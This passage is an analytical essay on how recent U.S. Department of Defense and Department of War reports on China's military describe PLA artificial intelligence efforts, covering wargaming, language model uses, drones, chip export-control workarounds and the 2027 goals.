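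Most of the 2024 passage on AI describes interests and plans. China has invested in autonomous vehicles, target recognition software and predictive maintenance, which forecasts when a part will fail so that mechanics can replace it first. The PLA plans to use machine learning in missile sensors, which "may" make the missiles more accurate. The Department also describes PLA "aspirations" to use AI in command systems to process reconnaissance data, recognize targets and support decisions. It says the PLA has already begun to use big data analytics to build a real-time picture of the battlefield. The PLA was still fielding the Integrated Command Platform, the automated command system that the Department described in 2017.

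According to the passage, the PLA and other defense organizations have held AI competitions and used public purchasing platforms to get access to civilian work on unmanned vehicles, image recognition and decision support. Outsiders can check this detail. A purchase notice is better evidence than a journal article because it shows that a military buyer wanted a product enough to ask for it, though it does not show that the product arrived or worked.

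The Department became more confident that the PLA was pursuing AI for wargaming. In 2024 it reported that Maj. Gen. Hu Xiaofeng, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University, had recommended generative AI for wargames and training. A year later the Department of War judged that the PLA was "almost certainly" working to add AI to its wargames, though it did not specify generative AI. The PLA is interested because it has not fought a war in decades and wants simulations that let a commander compare the likely results of several plans.

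The PLA is also training "blue forces" to imitate American equipment, organization and tactics. AI could run a simulated battle thousands of times, but if the model of the American side is wrong, every run would repeat the error. The PLA's lack of good data on foreign militaries, which the Department noted in 2020, is a problem here too.

### The S&T Commission in 2024 and 2025

In 2020 the Department left the S&T Commission out of its examples of CMC bodies involved in military-civil fusion. The 2024 edition corrects the omission and lists the commission first among the "lead military organs" that take part, ahead of the CMC's planning office, the Equipment Development Department and several military universities. The order may mean nothing, however, and the Department does not link the commission to any project, budget or AI program.

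The running text of the 2025 edition does not name the S&T Commission. It refers to the commission only indirectly, where it states that the two vice chairmen oversaw the CMC's "15 departments, commissions, and offices", which include the S&T Commission.

The 2025 edition's shorter length explains much of this omission. The main text of the 2024 edition fills 163 pages, while the 2025 edition reaches its appendix on page 75. In 2024 the Department spent about six pages on military-civil fusion and listed the kinds of organization involved, including the commission. In 2025 it covered the subject mainly in a few paragraphs of a chapter on special topics and dropped the list.

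Length does not fully explain why the 2025 edition omits the commission, because the Department still included several pages on corruption, covering people Xi had purged, and biographies of the theater commanders who would direct a war. The commission is a research policy body and fits neither group. The Department had also left it out of its pages on command in 2017. The omission is therefore poor evidence that the commission had lost influence in Beijing. The Party did not confirm the expulsion of the commission's former director, Zhao Xiaozhe, until October 2026, too late for the 2025 edition.

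The U.S. Department of Defense reported that since early 2022 Chinese officials had used the term "military-civil fusion" less in public and preferred "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities". Xi left the older term out of his report to the Party congress in October 2022. A search of Chinese documents for the older term would suggest that China was giving up the policy, but officials had mostly just renamed it.

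### What language models could do for the PLA

In the 2025 edition, the Department of War writes that the PLA "is still developing" the theory, doctrine and operational concepts for intelligentized warfare, and that it kept experimenting with AI during 2024. Xi had called for the intelligentization of the armed forces seven years earlier.

Doctrine matters because it sets out how units should fight with the equipment they have. If a brigade receives software that recommends targets, someone must decide whether a captain may act on a recommendation without asking a colonel, and what the captain should do when a scout's report conflicts with the recommendation. If each brigade decides these questions for itself, the brigades will struggle to fight together.

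This is harder because the PLA issues doctrine in generations, the last two of which began in 1999 and 2020. According to the Department, PLA leaders have complained that they cannot update doctrine continuously as they learn. The current generation's top document dates from November 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, but the PLA is still issuing dozens of lower-level texts that could reflect newer technology.

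The Department names three military uses for language models and for "reasoning" models built on them:

- They can write code to assist cyber operations.
- They can answer questions to assist military decisions.
- They can tailor synthetic content for influence operations, for example by rewriting one message for a dozen different audiences.

The Department says that the models "are useful for" these tasks, which would be equally true for the American or French armed forces. It does not say that the PLA uses them this way. It then says that conferences, research funds, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks give the PLA "an opportunity" to put private companies' breakthroughs into military systems.

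The 2025 edition also reports actual uses of AI, although not clearly by the PLA. The Department states as fact that Chinese "state-affiliated" hackers have used AI to study networks, help trick people into giving up access and refine the commands they run. It also judges that Spamouflage, an online influence operation, "almost certainly" spread material that included AI-generated content. In August 2024, its accounts promoted a deepfake video that appeared to show the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., with illicit drugs. The Department links Spamouflage to the Ministry of Public Security, China's civilian police ministry.

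Other parts of the Chinese state already use AI in hacking and propaganda, and the PLA is unlikely to ignore these methods. There is no comparable case of a PLA commander relying on a language model for a decision. That use is also the riskiest of the three, because an officer who gets a fluent but wrong answer about enemy air defenses may not discover the mistake in time, whereas a propagandist can discard a bad paragraph.

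The Department also reported that Chinese models narrowed the gap with the leading American ones in 2024. Later evidence supports this. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters can be downloaded. The lag may be longer on cyber tasks, where the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about half a year behind in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

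Downloadable weights matter to an army because they let it run a model on its own closed network without sending secrets to the developer. The quality of Chinese models therefore looks like a small obstacle for the PLA by late 2026. Connecting the models to military data, testing them and training officers to doubt their output is harder to see from outside, and benchmark scores do not measure it.

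### Drones that still need people

The 2025 edition's short section on China's AI industry begins by saying that, as of 2024, the defense industry was "researching, developing, and delivering" AI capabilities to the PLA. The Department of War describes deliveries as already under way, without a "probably", but it does not name a delivered system, a quantity or a unit that received one.

Chinese companies advertised several military drones and other unmanned systems, still in development, that were supposed to use AI to navigate and coordinate with one another. But the Department found that these "generally still require human operators" to program fixed targets in advance, steer by remote control or supply a great deal of other input. A drone that flies to preset coordinates is partly automated, but it cannot find a target that has moved.

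At the November 2024 air show in Zhuhai, exhibitors presented a model of a two-seat J-20 fighter that could control "loyal wingmen", drones that accompany a piloted aircraft. They also showed aircraft that could release drone swarms in flight and truck-mounted drone launchers. The Department judged that the AI features on offer were either "aspirational", including the loyal wingmen's AI and advanced swarming, or modest tools for narrow jobs.

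This judgment is more useful than those in the earlier editions. The Department had not asked how much the drones at the 2016 show could do on their own, and in 2020 it only repeated one company's claims about AI swarms. In the 2025 edition, it evaluated such claims.

Sellers at an air show have good reason to exaggerate, so their modest claims suggest that the technology on display really was modest. But the PLA has reason to hide its capabilities and may keep its best systems away from foreign cameras. The judgment is also two years old, and software changes quickly.

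The passage on satellites comes closest to describing a specific AI system in service, though the Department does not use the term AI there. It reports that the PLA was "investing in and fielding" new technologies, including automated detection and tracking from satellites in low orbit. Software that picks a ship out of an image and follows it would match the target recognition that the Department described as an aspiration a year earlier. But the phrase covers both investment and fielding, so it is unclear how far this technology had progressed.

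The Department also writes that AI and unmanned systems "increasingly appear" in PLA exercises and training. It links this to the PLA's study of the war in Ukraine, where both sides have used large numbers of drones. Systems that appear in exercises have gone a step beyond those described only in journal articles, but even a single experimental drone used in one drill would count as an appearance.

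### Five ways around the chip shortage

Large AI models need accelerators, chips designed to do very many calculations at once, and American export controls limit which of these China can buy. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Defense wrote that shrinking access to Western technology "may impede" progress toward an intelligentized military. The Department of War is more definite about China's civilian AI sector, stating that limited access to powerful accelerators still constrained it in 2024. It lists five ways China was trying to get around the problem.

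1. Chinese companies get more work out of weaker chips. In mid-2024, researchers at the AI company DeepSeek described changes to software and hardware that they said substantially improved a cluster of Nvidia's older A100 chips.
2. They stockpile. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, built up about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, and Huawei stored about a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory before controls on it took effect.
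3. They buy through shell companies and middlemen. Huawei obtained about two million dies for its Ascend 910B accelerator this way from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.
4. China invests in making its own chips. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said that a group of Chinese companies intended to bring 70 percent of the semiconductor supply chain into China by 2028. In May 2024 the government also put $47.5 billion into the third phase of its national chip fund.
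5. Government institutions try to bring in skilled people and designs from leading foreign chip companies, legally and illegally, so that Chinese engineers can copy the technology.

The Department says only that the 50,000 Hopper chips were "of various types", and the Hopper series includes weaker versions that Nvidia made for the Chinese market under export rules. Huawei's two million dies will också yield fewer than two million working accelerators. A die is the bare piece of silicon that does the calculating. Huawei must still combine it with memory and package the result, and some dies will fail along the way. Without enough memory, the extra dies would go unused, so Huawei's stockpile of memory is as important as its stockpile of dies.

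The methods also differ in how long they last. A stockpile runs down or goes out of date, and a supplier that discovers a shell company can stop selling to it. More efficient software helps for longer, but American companies can adopt the same techniques once DeepSeek publishes them. Only domestic production could end the dependence, and the Department reports that China still faced limits in manufacturing and in packaging different chips together. It judged that China remained behind the West in the most advanced graphics chips through 2024.

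The five examples concern companies and government institutions, which are linked to the PLA through military-civil fusion. None shows a chip reaching the PLA itself. The shortage may also affect some weapons less than others. Training a large language model takes thousands of accelerators in a data center, whereas a drone can recognize a tank with a much smaller and cheaper chip. Export controls could therefore slow the development of AI that advises Chinese commanders but do little to limit AI-equipped drones.

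### The 2027 goals, with less about AI

The Department used the word "intelligentized" on the first page of its 2021 preface to explain the PLA's 2027 milestone. The word does not appear in the preface or executive summary of the 2025 edition. The summary mentions military AI once, in a sentence that also covers biotechnology and hypersonic missiles. It gives more prominence to the threat to American territory, as did press coverage such as Noury (2025), *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*.

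The Party's public goal for 2027 has not changed, but the Department of War now explains it in terms of three "strategic capabilities" that the PLA has linked to the goal. The department adds that China set the goal internally in late 2019, about a year before announcing it, and has kept important requirements secret.

The Department thinks **strategic decisive victory** "likely" means being able to win a war at an acceptable cost. It thinks the PLA "probably" measures this ability against a war over Taiwan that involves the United States, the hardest case the PLA plans for.

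**Strategic counterbalance** likely means having enough nuclear and other strategic power to deter the United States from intervening, or to limit what it does.

**Strategic deterrence and control** likely means having enough forces left over to keep other countries from joining the war or exploiting it, for example by pressing a border claim while the PLA is busy.

AI could contribute to all three, but the Department doesn't define any of them in terms of AI. A larger nuclear arsenal would serve the second even if the PLA never fought an intelligentized war. The new account is a better guide to what Chinese leaders want from their forces, but it contains less about the technology.

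In the executive summary, the Department states without qualification that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Later in the same edition, it judges that China's leaders "probably" see their capabilities for a Taiwan campaign as improving but remain unsure that the PLA could seize the island while holding off the United States. Both statements can be true, since leaders may have doubts in 2024 and still expect to be ready in 2027. But the summary alone gives a more confident picture than the body of the text supports.

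The body of the report contains other reasons for doubt. The Department writes that the PLA's navy "almost certainly" lacks the conventional air and sea transport for a large landing on Taiwan, and it saw no sign that the navy was greatly expanding its fleet of landing ships. The Department also thinks that the removal of so many senior officers for corruption "likely" affects progress toward 2027, though it finds the size of the effect hard to judge. AI would not solve either problem, though better software could help a commander choose a landing site.

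No 2026 edition had appeared by December 5, 2026, but the previous two did not come out until December 18 and December 23.
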